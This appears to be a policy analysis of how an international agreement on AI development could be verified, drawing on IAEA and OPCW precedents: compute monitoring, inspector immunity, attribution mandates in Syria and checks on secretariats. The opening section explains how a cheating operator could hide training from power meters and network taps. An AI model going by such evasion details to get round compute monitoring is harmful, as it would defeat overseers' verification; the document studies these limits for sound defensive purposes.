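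An AI body could also copy the test-ban model by sending the hashes to every member. Nobody could read the records from the hashes, but members could prove it if the secretariat lost or replaced a record.

The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving unnoticed, but it would not detect the training directly. It works only if guards and inspections rule out hidden cables and radio links. A company that used a secret model only inside the same building might escape it.

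Power meters would address part of that gap, since every computation uses electricity. But a cheating operator can run the declared work more efficiently than the inspectors expect and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this allows on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a less precise number format that the chip processes faster. This figure combines several worst cases that may never occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41 per cent.

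The limit fell to about 6 per cent under the tightest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work. The Lowy Institute is more hopeful about meters, citing early results that suggest patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. That may help with honest operators, but Kimpson and colleagues note that existing classifiers lose accuracy when someone disguises the work.

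### What is ready

| Method | State of development | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Feasible within two years | Shows chips moving in and out, not what they compute |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Omit privately owned data centres |
| Power meters | Usable now for rough checks | Leave much room for hidden work |
| Taps on outside connections | Specified, with a demonstration device still to build | Need a sealed building and a trusted place to check records |
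| Chip attestation | Limited versions exist | Depends on the chip's designer and can miss undeclared work |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototype | Years of development and replacement |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is the source of the entry for data-centre entrances, and it also says that international inspectors would probably install their own cameras. Ansari rates the methods a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, among the least mature, and argues that inspectors should, like the IAEA, aim for equipment that reveals tampering rather than equipment that nobody can break.

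Others doubt that inspectors need special hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for a large company whose staff are free to talk, but a government trying to cheat could use a small, loyal team at a site the inspectors had never seen. Baker and colleagues also think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but say their success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

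The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips whose use its technical body cannot verify, and inspectors or approved devices would keep checking that the chips stay off. Power meters are much better suited to this check than to verifying what running chips do, because idle hardware should draw almost no power. But the body's staff would be deciding whether billions of dollars' worth of hardware could run, so every owner would have a strong interest in their opinion of the monitoring equipment.

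## Legal immunity for inspectors, samples and data

Even if a government cannot tamper with inspectors' equipment, it can confiscate the equipment or arrest the person carrying it. International organisations guard against this with functional immunity, which protects their staff from national courts and police for acts done in an official capacity. It covers an inspector's report and what she says to a plant manager during an inspection, but not her private debts.

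Immunity protects technical judgment because a government that can arrest an inspector, sue her or read her notes can also offer to stop in return for favourable findings. The International Court of Justice gave a second reason in 1949, after gunmen killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. Staff must be able to rely on the organisation's protection, so that they need no one else's. An inspector who needed her own government to get her out of a foreign cell might find it hard to be strict with that government later. The Court quoted this reasoning in 1999 in *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur*.

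### What the treaties cover

The IAEA's immunities come mainly from its *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959). Members accept it only "if they see fit" and may attach reservations. Safeguards agreements help make up for this. Iran's, for example, requires it to apply the relevant immunities to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspectors' immunities in its Verification Annex, so every member has to grant them.

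| | IAEA agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors | No arrest or detention, and no legal process over official acts | Much the same protection from arrest and courts as diplomats, while in the country |
| Papers | Inviolable, so officials may not search or seize them | Inviolable |
| Samples | Not named, but property in the agency's custody is immune from search and confiscation | Inviolable, subject to the Convention's own rules |
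| Equipment | Immune as agency property, wherever it is | Inviolable if approved and carried by the team |
| Communications | Codes, couriers and sealed bags, with no censorship | Codes, and contact with headquarters throughout the stay |
| After service ends | Immunity continues for official acts | Immunity continues for official acts |
| Who can waive immunity | The agency | The Director-General, expressly |
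| If a state alleges abuse | Consultations, then the International Court of Justice | Consultations with the Director-General |

The IAEA's inspectors have these personal protections only "so far as is necessary" for their work, so a state could argue that a particular search did not hinder the inspection. The Convention's diplomatic standard leaves less room for that argument, but it also protects private conduct. An inspector who injured someone while driving to dinner could leave the country without facing a local court, unless the Director-General waived her immunity.

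The IAEA must waive an inspector's immunity where it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the agency. The OPCW's Director-General may waive immunity under a similar test but is not required to. In practice, both rules leave an inspector's legal protection largely to the head of the secretariat, whom governments can press in the ways described earlier. Neither treaty gives the inspector a right to contest a waiver.

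The IAEA and the OPCW have agreements with their host countries, Austria and the Netherlands, that protect their headquarters, where the files are kept. Local police may enter only with the Director-General's consent. Under the 1959 agreement, no country may expel an official over official acts. A country can expel an official for abusing the right of residence in private life, but for most staff its foreign minister must approve the order after consulting the Director-General.

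Police officers and judges apply national law, so a government also has to write the immunities into its own statutes. Britain has done this for the IAEA. *Part V Experts*, a section of the British rules, gives visiting inspectors immunity from lawsuits, arrest and seizure of their baggage.

### Two UN experts and their own governments

In 1985 a UN panel on discrimination and minorities asked one of its members, Dumitru Mazilu of Romania, to write a report on human rights and youth. He never came to Geneva to present it. Romania said he had a serious heart condition and had retired. Mazilu wrote that the authorities had forced him to retire and refused him a travel permit. He also wrote that a Foreign Ministry commission had asked him to give up the report, and that he and his family were under strong pressure. In 1988 the UN's telegrams did not reach him and its Bucharest office could not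 find him. A Romanian diplomat said any visit to him would interfere in Romania's internal affairs.

In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989), the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected Romania's argument that experts have no immunity in the country where they live. The UN's 1946 convention on immunities bars national delegates from invoking several of their immunities against their own government, but it makes no such exception for officials and experts. The court concluded that experts are immune at home too, unless their state has made a valid reservation, as the United States and Mexico had done. It also held that an expert can be on a "mission" without travelling.

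The judges decided that the immunity applied to Mazilu but did not rule on whether Romania had violated it. Romania had refused in advance to let the Court settle disputes under the convention, but the UN could still ask for an advisory opinion. The Romanian government fell a week after the opinion, so nobody learned whether it would have complied.

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, commented on Malaysian court cases in a 1995 interview with a British magazine. Companies and a lawyer sued him for defamation, and by November 1997 the claims came to roughly $112 million. The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official role and was therefore immune.

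Malaysia's foreign minister left this finding out of his certificate to the court and in effect invited the judge to decide for herself whether Cumaraswamy was immune. She treated the Secretary-General's note as only an opinion, refused to dismiss the case and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs. In April 1999 the International Court of Justice found by 14 votes to one that he was immune. It also found that Malaysia should have passed the Secretary-General's finding to its courts, that the courts should have decided the question of immunity first, and that Cumaraswamy should not bear any of the costs.

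The UN had wanted the Secretary-General alone to decide whether an expert had acted officially. The Court instead held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption, which national courts can set aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

Both opinions interpret the UN's 1946 convention, but the IAEA's agreement copies the clause on experts almost word for word, so the same reading should protect its inspectors. Cumaraswamy's case is the closer precedent for an AI verification body because private parties brought the lawsuits. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could likewise sue an inspector over a damaging report, even if its government stayed out of the dispute. Mazilu's case shows the limits of immunity, since a home government can withhold a passport or frighten a relative without taking anyone to court.

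### Detentions in Iraq and Iran

In September 1991 Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after they refused to hand over documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had already promised in writing to respect the inspectors' immunity. The inspectors described the standoff to headquarters and journalists by satellite telephone, and Iraq let them go with the documents after the Security Council intervened. Their right to communicate probably protected them more than their immunity from detention.

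On 28 October 2019, guards at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant stopped an IAEA inspector after an explosives detector sounded an alarm. Iran cancelled her accreditation and briefly prevented her from leaving the country. Diplomats told Reuters that Iran had also taken her travel documents.

Iran had the legal right to refuse an inspector, as it did again in 2023. It may also have had the right to search her bag, because the 1959 agreement treats an inspector's baggage like a diplomat's, which a state may examine when it has serious grounds for suspicion. But nothing in the agreement allowed Iran to hold her. The agency disputed Iran's account and called it unacceptable to stop an inspector from leaving.

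The Board of Governors discussed the incident at a special meeting on 7 November, where American and European diplomats protested. It adopted no resolution, and Iran faced no visible consequences. The inspector's colleagues continued to work in Iran, now knowing that they could be temporarily detained after an alarm at a gate.

### Iran's suspension of cooperation

On 25 June 2025, the day after the war with Israel ended, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law, which the president put into effect on 2 July, required the Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection. The agency's remaining inspectors left the country on 4 July.

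Iranian politicians and media also threatened Grossi, whom they accused of helping Israel. The hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* called for his execution as a spy, and Ali Larijani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, warned of a reckoning after the war. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats. Iran's ambassador to the UN said that Iran posed no danger to Grossi or his inspectors. Grossi had full diplomatic immunity, but that could not protect him from an assassin, and a junior inspector could reasonably wonder whether Iran's security services believed the accusation.

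Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume other inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had started the process of restoring UN sanctions in late August, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. In November the Board demanded, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

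In June 2026 Grossi was still confident, telling reporters that inspections were "going to happen" (South China Morning Post, *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA*, 2026). By mid-September his inspectors had had almost no access for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026). Iran called routine inspections "materially impracticable" while the attacks on it continued (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Its mission in Vienna blamed the attackers, saying they had forced the agency to withdraw its inspectors (Novosti, *Iranci izbacuju strance*).

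In November 2026 Iran was still barring inspectors from its damaged nuclear sites and had let them into only the Bushehr plant, which had not been attacked, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026). Grossi told reporters on 18 November that Iran was not cooperating and that his inspectors needed to go back. He could not say what had happened to the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium Iran had before June 2025. The IAEA also could not establish the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, Novosti reported. Grossi had proposed a gradual return, starting with technical talks and a status report on the undamaged plants. Iran answered that the security situation ruled out talks for the time being, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

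Iran has a point about safety, since Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear sites several times and damaged sites may contain unexploded bombs. But this does not explain why inspectors cannot visit the undamaged plants, or why Iran will not say where the uranium is. Immunity does little to help here because it protects inspectors from a state that has let them in, and a state that wants to avoid their findings can keep them out.

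### What an organisation can do

The secretariat can protest, as it did in 2019, but a protest works only on a government that cares about its reputation. The Director-General can report the case to the Board, but its members may be reluctant to act because of their other dealings with the offending state. Iran took the Board's resolution of November 2025 as an occasion to abandon the one arrangement that might have brought inspectors back.

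Withdrawing the inspectors protects them, but a state with something to hide may welcome their departure. Withdrawal puts pressure on the state only when others are willing to impose consequences if the inspectors leave, as the Security Council was in 1997. A partial withdrawal would sometimes make more sense. The agency could move the threatened staff out but keep its cameras and its access to one plant.

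The 1959 agreement also allows for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which both sides must accept as decisive. The IAEA has never used this route over a detained inspector. The Court took six to nine months in each of the two UN cases, whereas Iran released its inspector within days. An opinion could still settle the law for the next case, and the agency could have requested one after 2019 with little downside. But in the UN cases, a council of governments had to agree to request the opinion, and an organisation's members may prefer not to pursue a short detention.

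### Files on someone else's server

An AI verification body would bring back few samples, but it would hold logs, test results and records of computing work, perhaps on servers rented from a cloud company in a third country. The IAEA's agreement looks suitable for this because it makes all the agency's documents inviolable "wherever located" and protects its property regardless of who holds it. The drafters were probably thinking of bank vaults and warehouses, but the wording also fits a rented server.

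The agreement binds governments that have accepted it, not companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad. A court can also forbid the provider to tell its customer. The secretariat might never learn of the order, and then the Director-General could not invoke the presumption from Cumaraswamy's case. American law does protect the archives of international organisations that the president has designated, but the president can withdraw this protection by executive order.

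Immunity also does not oblige anyone to keep providing a service. AP reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. Whatever happened in that case, a secretariat that inspects American AI companies should not depend on one of them for its email.

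Estonia has partly solved this problem by keeping backups of state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 treaty that gives the servers protection similar to an embassy's. An AI verification body could sign a similar treaty with a country that hosts its servers, and own the machines itself. If it had to use a commercial cloud, it could encrypt the files and keep the keys at headquarters, so that the provider could hand over only unreadable data. It would still have to decrypt the files to analyse them, and should do so on its own computers.

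The Chemical Weapons Convention would need more rewriting. Its immunities for inspectors run from their arrival in a country to their departure, so they would not cover an analyst who reads a data centre's logs from The Hague. The ruling in Mazilu's case that a mission does not require travel helps only where the text uses the word "mission". The Convention's clause on equipment covers what inspectors carry, so it would not clearly protect a power meter that stays in a data centre for years. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by protecting the inspection itself, including its data and devices, wherever the staff are.

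None of these texts protects people who answer inspectors' questions. An engineer who told inspectors about an undeclared training run could face prosecution at home, or a lawsuit from her employer for breaking a confidentiality agreement. To protect her, members would have to promise not to prosecute people for truthful answers to inspectors, and to bar companies from suing over those answers.

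## Mandates to name the party responsible for an attack

Some governments want a secretariat to attribute attacks, meaning to find out who used a banned weapon as well as whether anyone did. Attribution puts far more pressure on the staff than fact-finding does. A report that someone bombed a village with sarin leaves every government free to blame its enemies. During the Syrian civil war, President Bashar al-Assad's government and its ally Russia sometimes agreed that an attack had involved chemicals but blamed rebels. A report naming the Syrian air force contradicts that claim. It can lead to sanctions, prosecutions or air strikes, and it embarrasses the accused government's allies.

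Evidence of who carried out an attack is also easier to dispute than evidence of which chemical was used. A laboratory can find sarin in a soil sample, and a second laboratory can repeat the analysis. To name a culprit, investigators have to combine bomb fragments, flight records, witness statements and intelligence from governments, and then judge which explanation fits best.

A mandate to name the party responsible for an attack can be standing, so that it lasts until someone repeals it, or renewable, so that it lapses unless a governing body votes to extend it. Governments have tried both kinds for attacks in Syria.

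### From fact-finding to the first attribution

The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up the Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014, after reports that helicopters were dropping chlorine on Syrian towns. Its terms of reference, which Syria had accepted, let it establish whether chemicals had been used as weapons but not who had used them.

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for attacks the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. Its mandate ran for one year, and the Council renewed it in November 2016.

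The Mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for using mustard agent at Marea in August 2015. In its last report, in October 2017, it blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh and Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. The UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2017) repeats the investigators' statement that they had "sufficient information to be confident" of both findings.

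The mandate was due to expire in mid-November. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, Russia vetoed an early renewal and argued, defensibly, that the Council should read the report first. After the report named Syria as responsible, Russia proposed a renewal that would have made the investigators re-examine the case. On 16 November Russia vetoed a rival American draft. Bolivia then put the Russian text to a vote, and only four of the Council's 15 members supported it. A day later Russia vetoed a Japanese draft that would have extended the mandate by 30 days, and the Mechanism closed. In 2024 another Russian veto ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

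Russia's criticism of the report had some substance. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, for security reasons, and had taken no samples at the air base from which they believed the aircraft had flown. But Russia could end the whole investigation, and it would let the investigation continue only if one finding was re-examined.

The investigators published that finding despite the threat. Whether the threat affected their other cases is harder to judge. They named a culprit in four of the first nine cases they examined, and outsiders cannot tell whether they held back in the other five out of honest caution or fear of losing the mandate. A renewable mandate could also bias investigators in the opposite direction, because those who need nine votes for renewal have a reason to please the governments that sponsor them.

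### The vote of June 2018

Britain and ten other governments then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and asked for a special session of the Conference. No member had requested one since 2002, the year the Conference dismissed José Bustani, according to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records how each state voted. Nine governments, including China, Iran, Russia and Syria, opposed even the agenda. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none won more than 23 votes. On 27 June the Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with India and South Africa among those against. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 26 abstentions.

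The 82 states made up 77 per cent of those voting for or against but only 42 per cent of the OPCW's members. The proposal to create the new team passed because the Conference counts only votes for and against, the same rule that had made it easy to dismiss Bustani. If the Conference needed two-thirds of all its members, as the Executive Council does, the proposal would have required 129 votes and failed.

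The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) orders the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria and sets no end date. It covers cases where the Fact-Finding Mission finds that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not issue a report. The secretariat reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

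Russia and other opponents argued that the Convention gives the secretariat no power to assign blame, so members would have to amend the treaty first. Syria or Russia could have blocked an amendment, because a single opposing vote defeats it. The opponents also argued that only the Security Council may assign responsibility in matters of international peace.

The decision relies on Article VIII of the Convention, which lets the Conference decide any question within the treaty's scope and review compliance. It also cites a clause in the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything they learn that might identify the origin of the weapons. The decision repeats the word "origin" in its instructions to the secretariat.

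The party a weapon came from may not be the one that used it, for example if rebels fire a captured shell, so the word "origin" does not settle the matter. The clause also concerns information that inspectors come across, and does not give them the power to search for culprits. The general powers in Article VIII are a better basis for naming the attacker. Under the Convention, the governing organs are supposed to deal with violations, which is hard to do without knowing who committed them. The objection about the Security Council is even weaker, since the new team can't impose any penalty. No international court has ruled on either objection.

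### Five reports

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Its five reports cover seven incidents.

| Report | Incident | Weapon | Party named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, with a helicopter of the elite Tiger Forces |
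| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the control of the Tiger Forces |

All five apply the same standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened. International fact-finding commissions commonly use this standard, which is well below what a criminal court needs to convict. According to the Kafr Zeita report, OPCW (2026), the team cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. The public version blacks out the name of the colonel who commanded the Tiger Forces.

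The team took seriously the old Syrian government's claim that someone had staged such attacks. For Kafr Zeita, it compared four scenarios, in two of which someone had planted the chlorine cylinder to incriminate the government. Outside specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories for the cylinder, and chemists examined its paint, its corrosion and the remains of its brass valve for signs of a chlorine release. None of the nine outside experts had worked on the incident before. The team itself included people from all five OPCW regional groups.

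The team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and it has to wait for the Fact-Finding Mission to confirm an attack before investigating it. The mission confirmed the Kafr Zeita attack in January 2022, more than five years after it happened, and the team opened its own investigation in March 2024. A government that wanted to protect an ally could therefore try to slow or discredit the Fact-Finding Mission instead of the team. The mission's report on Douma is still in dispute.

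Attribution had consequences for Syria. After the first report, the Executive Council voted in July 2020 to condemn the attacks and, according to HSToday, concluded that Syria must have kept undeclared weapons. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time it had done this to a member over its conduct. Syria continued to deny the accusations, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* quotes its foreign ministry calling the Saraqib report "fabricated".

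### Since the fall of Assad

Assad's government had kept the team out of Syria. In February 2025, two months after he fled, a team member entered the country for the first time, with the Director-General. The new president promised full access. The team returned in June and September 2025 and received official documents about the Kafr Zeita attack. Security and logistical problems kept it from reaching the town, though its experts expected to find little there after nine years.

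Koblentz notes that by October 2026 Syria's new government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents on the old weapons programme. The documents should make attribution easier, but they come from people who fought Assad and benefit from findings against him. The team will need to authenticate them as carefully as it would anything his government supplied.

The Conference restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Syria is also moving towards trials. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The team's reports can identify the incident and often the military unit, but prosecutors still have to prove what each person did.

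The team may remain unable to investigate the deadliest attack, in which sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The attack took place eight months before the Fact-Finding Mission existed. The team says it can investigate an attack only after the mission has confirmed it, so the mission would first have to take up a case that UN investigators confirmed 13 years ago.

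### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

Those investigators worked under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s. Any UN member can report an alleged chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General decides whether to investigate, without a vote that could be vetoed. The UN has no standing team of investigators. It keeps rosters of experts and laboratories that governments nominate, and calls on them when a case arises.

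In 2013 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon put the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström in charge of a team drawn from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The team was already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations when the rockets hit Ghouta, and within four weeks it confirmed that sarin had been used. Its terms of reference did not allow it to name the attacker. But its report included the angles at which two rockets had struck, and outside analysts used them to trace the rockets back to a Syrian military base. Other experts later estimated that the rockets could not have flown that far. The UN had avoided making an accusation, but the public was left with a less reliable one from outsiders.

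Governments cannot easily cut off a roster's funding, because it has no permanent investigators whose salaries they could stop. But they choose which experts to nominate and when to release them from their jobs, and the experts return to those jobs afterwards. In 2013 the Secretary-General could borrow OPCW inspectors who were used to working together. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so after a biological attack the Secretary-General would have to rely much more on the rosters.

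### What it takes to end each mandate

| | Duration | Could name a culprit | How it can end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-Finding Mission | No end date | No | The Director-General or the governing organs close it |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | About a year at a time | Yes | A permanent member of the Security Council vetoes renewal |
| Investigation and Identification Team | No end date | Yes, in Syria | Two-thirds of the votes cast in the Conference |
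| Secretary-General's Mechanism | No end date | Not in 2013 | A new UN resolution |

A standing mandate shifts the burden of winning a vote from its supporters to its opponents. If the Conference had to renew the team's mandate by its usual two-thirds majority and the same 82 states supported it, 42 votes against would be enough to end it. To repeal a standing mandate against those 82 states, its opponents would need 164 votes, and the OPCW has only 111 other members.

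The difference matters because Russia may be able to gather 42 votes. It received 46 in November 2026, when it failed to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. Poland won 117 in the same election, and states that voted for Russia would not necessarily vote against attribution. Still, a yearly renewal would give Russia a chance to bargain every year.

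Because a standing mandate is hard to repeal, creating one is also a bigger step, and members kept this one narrow. Outside Syria, the 2018 decision lets the Director-General help identify attackers only if the state where the attack took place is investigating it and asks for help. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for using tear gas as a weapon in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Designated laboratories had confirmed the gas in samples from a trench that Ukraine said a Russian drone had attacked. Russia denies using illegal munitions. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called independent identification by the OPCW the necessary next step and asked other members to support it.

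### A standing mandate with a voted budget

The 2018 decision sets no staff size, spending limit or timetable for the team. Members set its funding in the OPCW's budget, which they still adopted every year in 2018. The Director-General decides how to use the staff.

Opponents tried to block the team's funding almost immediately. In November 2018 Russia and its allies voted against the first budget that included money for the team, and lost by 99 to 27. They lost again a year later, by 106 to 19. Blocking either budget would have taken more than a third of the votes. The team's money was part of a single budget for the whole organisation, so members who wanted to stop the team also had to vote against funding every other inspection. This protection would be weaker if members voted on each programme separately.

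The standing mandate has survived hostile votes, but it does not protect the team from a funding shortfall. In 2026 most of the shortfall came from the United States, which had co-sponsored the 2018 decision. Neither TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) nor The Times of Israel mentions the team in its account of Dallafior's December pause. The team's analysts can presumably keep working on documents at headquarters, but the pause would cover trips to interview witnesses or collect evidence in Syria. That is a serious loss after years in which Damascus kept the team out.

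Voluntary contributions could pay for some of this work. Britain has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's Syria trust fund since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. But money from governments with a stake in the outcome is a bigger problem for attribution than for destroying old bombs, because an accused state can say that its enemies paid for the finding.

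Nobody knows how the team would fare if a major funder wanted to protect the accused. It has named Assad's air force and Islamic State, and neither had an ally among the governments that provide most of the OPCW's budget, except perhaps China, which voted against creating the team. A finding against a close American ally would be a much harder test. Members could prepare by paying several years of the team's costs into a separate account, with each state contributing in proportion to its normal dues. This would be fairly cheap because the team is small, and a government that disliked a finding could not get its money back.

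## Checks on the secretariat itself

A secretariat that can name an air force as the attacker can also be wrong or hide a result that embarrasses it. The rules that stop governments from interfering in its technical judgments also make such failures harder to find. At the OPCW, the Director-General hires the inspectors, makes the final decision on a document's classification, and decides whether to investigate a suspected leak. The Director-General can also answer a government's awkward question by citing the independence of the staff.

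### Who may look at what

The OPCW and the IAEA have similar checks, and most of them stop short of the evidence in a particular case.

| Check | Who runs it | What it covers | Can it reach technical judgment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External auditor | A national audit office chosen by the members | Accounts and management | No |
| Internal oversight office | Staff under the Director-General | Waste, misconduct, compliance with procedure | Only whether staff followed the procedure |
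| Scientific advisory board | Outside experts appointed by the Director-General | Methods and new technology | Methods in general, not single cases |
| Administrative tribunal | Independent judges | Disputes between staff and employer | Only by accident, through the documents in a case |
| Whistleblower rules | Mostly the secretariat | Reports of misconduct, and retaliation | Rarely, since a scientific disagreement is not misconduct |
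| Governing organs | Member states | Whatever the Director-General reports | Yes, but by a political vote |

India's audit office won the contract to audit the IAEA from 2022 to 2027, although the agency does not inspect India's nuclear weapons programme. This is tolerable because the auditor has no say in whether a state's uranium is accounted for.

Internal oversight staff can get much closer to the inspectors' work, but they answer to the person they may have to investigate. OPCW (2025), the secretariat's report on its programmes, places the Office of Internal Oversight under executive management, alongside the legal adviser and the office that guards confidential files.

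The OPCW's 25-member Scientific Advisory Board advises the Director-General, who passes the advice on to governments. In 2018 and 2019 a group under the board studied how inspectors should collect and handle evidence, but it did not review the OPCW's most disputed case, which was under way at the time.

Staff of an international organisation cannot sue it in national courts, because it is immune. The International Labour Organization's tribunal hears their complaints instead. It began in 1927 as the League of Nations' tribunal and opened to other organisations in 1949, according to ILO (2015). It can restrain a powerful head of an organisation. In 2018 it overturned decisions by the European Patent Office's president to dismiss two staff union leaders and demote a third, as Wolters Kluwer's *Tribunal ILO reverses dismissals and downgrading of SUEPO leaders* reports.

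Whistleblowers have done less well at the tribunal. In February 2025 it rejected a claim by Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization (WHO) official who said the WHO had punished him over a report on Italy's response to COVID-19. The WHO had withdrawn the report within a day of publishing it. The WHO's appeal board had thought he was most likely entitled to protection, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*.

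The UN's whistleblower policy allows staff to take concerns outside the organisation in narrow circumstances, for example to prevent serious harm to public health when they have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. An inspector who thinks a colleague has misread a sample would struggle to meet that test. The OPCW's secrecy rules are stricter, and they apply even after people leave.

The OPCW secretariat reports to governments often. OPCW (2026) is its 152nd monthly report on Syria. But delegates rarely see drafts, and when they suspect something is missing, they have to ask the Director-General for it.

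### Two cylinders in Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, dozens of people died in an apartment building. Two yellow gas cylinders turned up nearby. One lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through a roof, and the other was on a balcony, over a hole into the room below.

The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for the deaths and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the scene. The inspectors of the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission arrived about two weeks after the deaths, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. By then the main governments had publicly taken sides, and local people had buried the dead, so the inspectors never examined a body.

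Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist on the mission, wrote most of a first draft of more than 100 pages. Maté (2026) reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that senior officials then tried to issue a rewritten version that wrongly claimed evidence of chemical weapons use, and that Whelan stopped it with a last-minute email. Aaron Maté writes for The Grayzone, an outlet that has campaigned on the dissenters' side. In July 2018, OPCW managers published a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. The OPCW points out that Whelan agreed to this report in writing, but that is compatible with Maté's account, in which Whelan objected to an earlier version.

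The mission then consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, before the final report came out on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas, and said the gas had possibly come from the two cylinders (Al-Bab, *Leaked OPCW documents*, 2019). It could not tie the victims' symptoms to a particular chemical because it had no autopsies or samples from the dead.

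### What the dissenters objected to

Whelan's main complaint concerned toxicology. In June 2018 he and two colleagues travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists. Leaked documents show that these experts ruled out chlorine as the cause of death, because the victims had collapsed in piles without trying to escape and had foamed rapidly at the mouth and nose. According to one account of the meeting, they also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report mentioned neither their opinion nor the consultation.

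Whelan (2026) also argues that the mission dropped a finding about trichlorophenols, a group of chlorinated compounds. He says their levels in the Douma samples were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment.

The other dissenter, Ian Henderson, was an engineer who had helped the mission measure and process the cylinders. He concluded in a paper that someone had more probably placed them by hand than dropped them from the air. In May 2019 the paper appeared on the website of a British academic group that disputed the chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW said the paper touched on who was responsible, which the mission had no authority to examine, and sent it to the new Investigation and Identification Team.

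That was a poor reason for keeping the argument out of the final report. Whether a cylinder fell from the sky bears on whether an attack happened at all, and the mission had hired its own experts to study the same cylinders.

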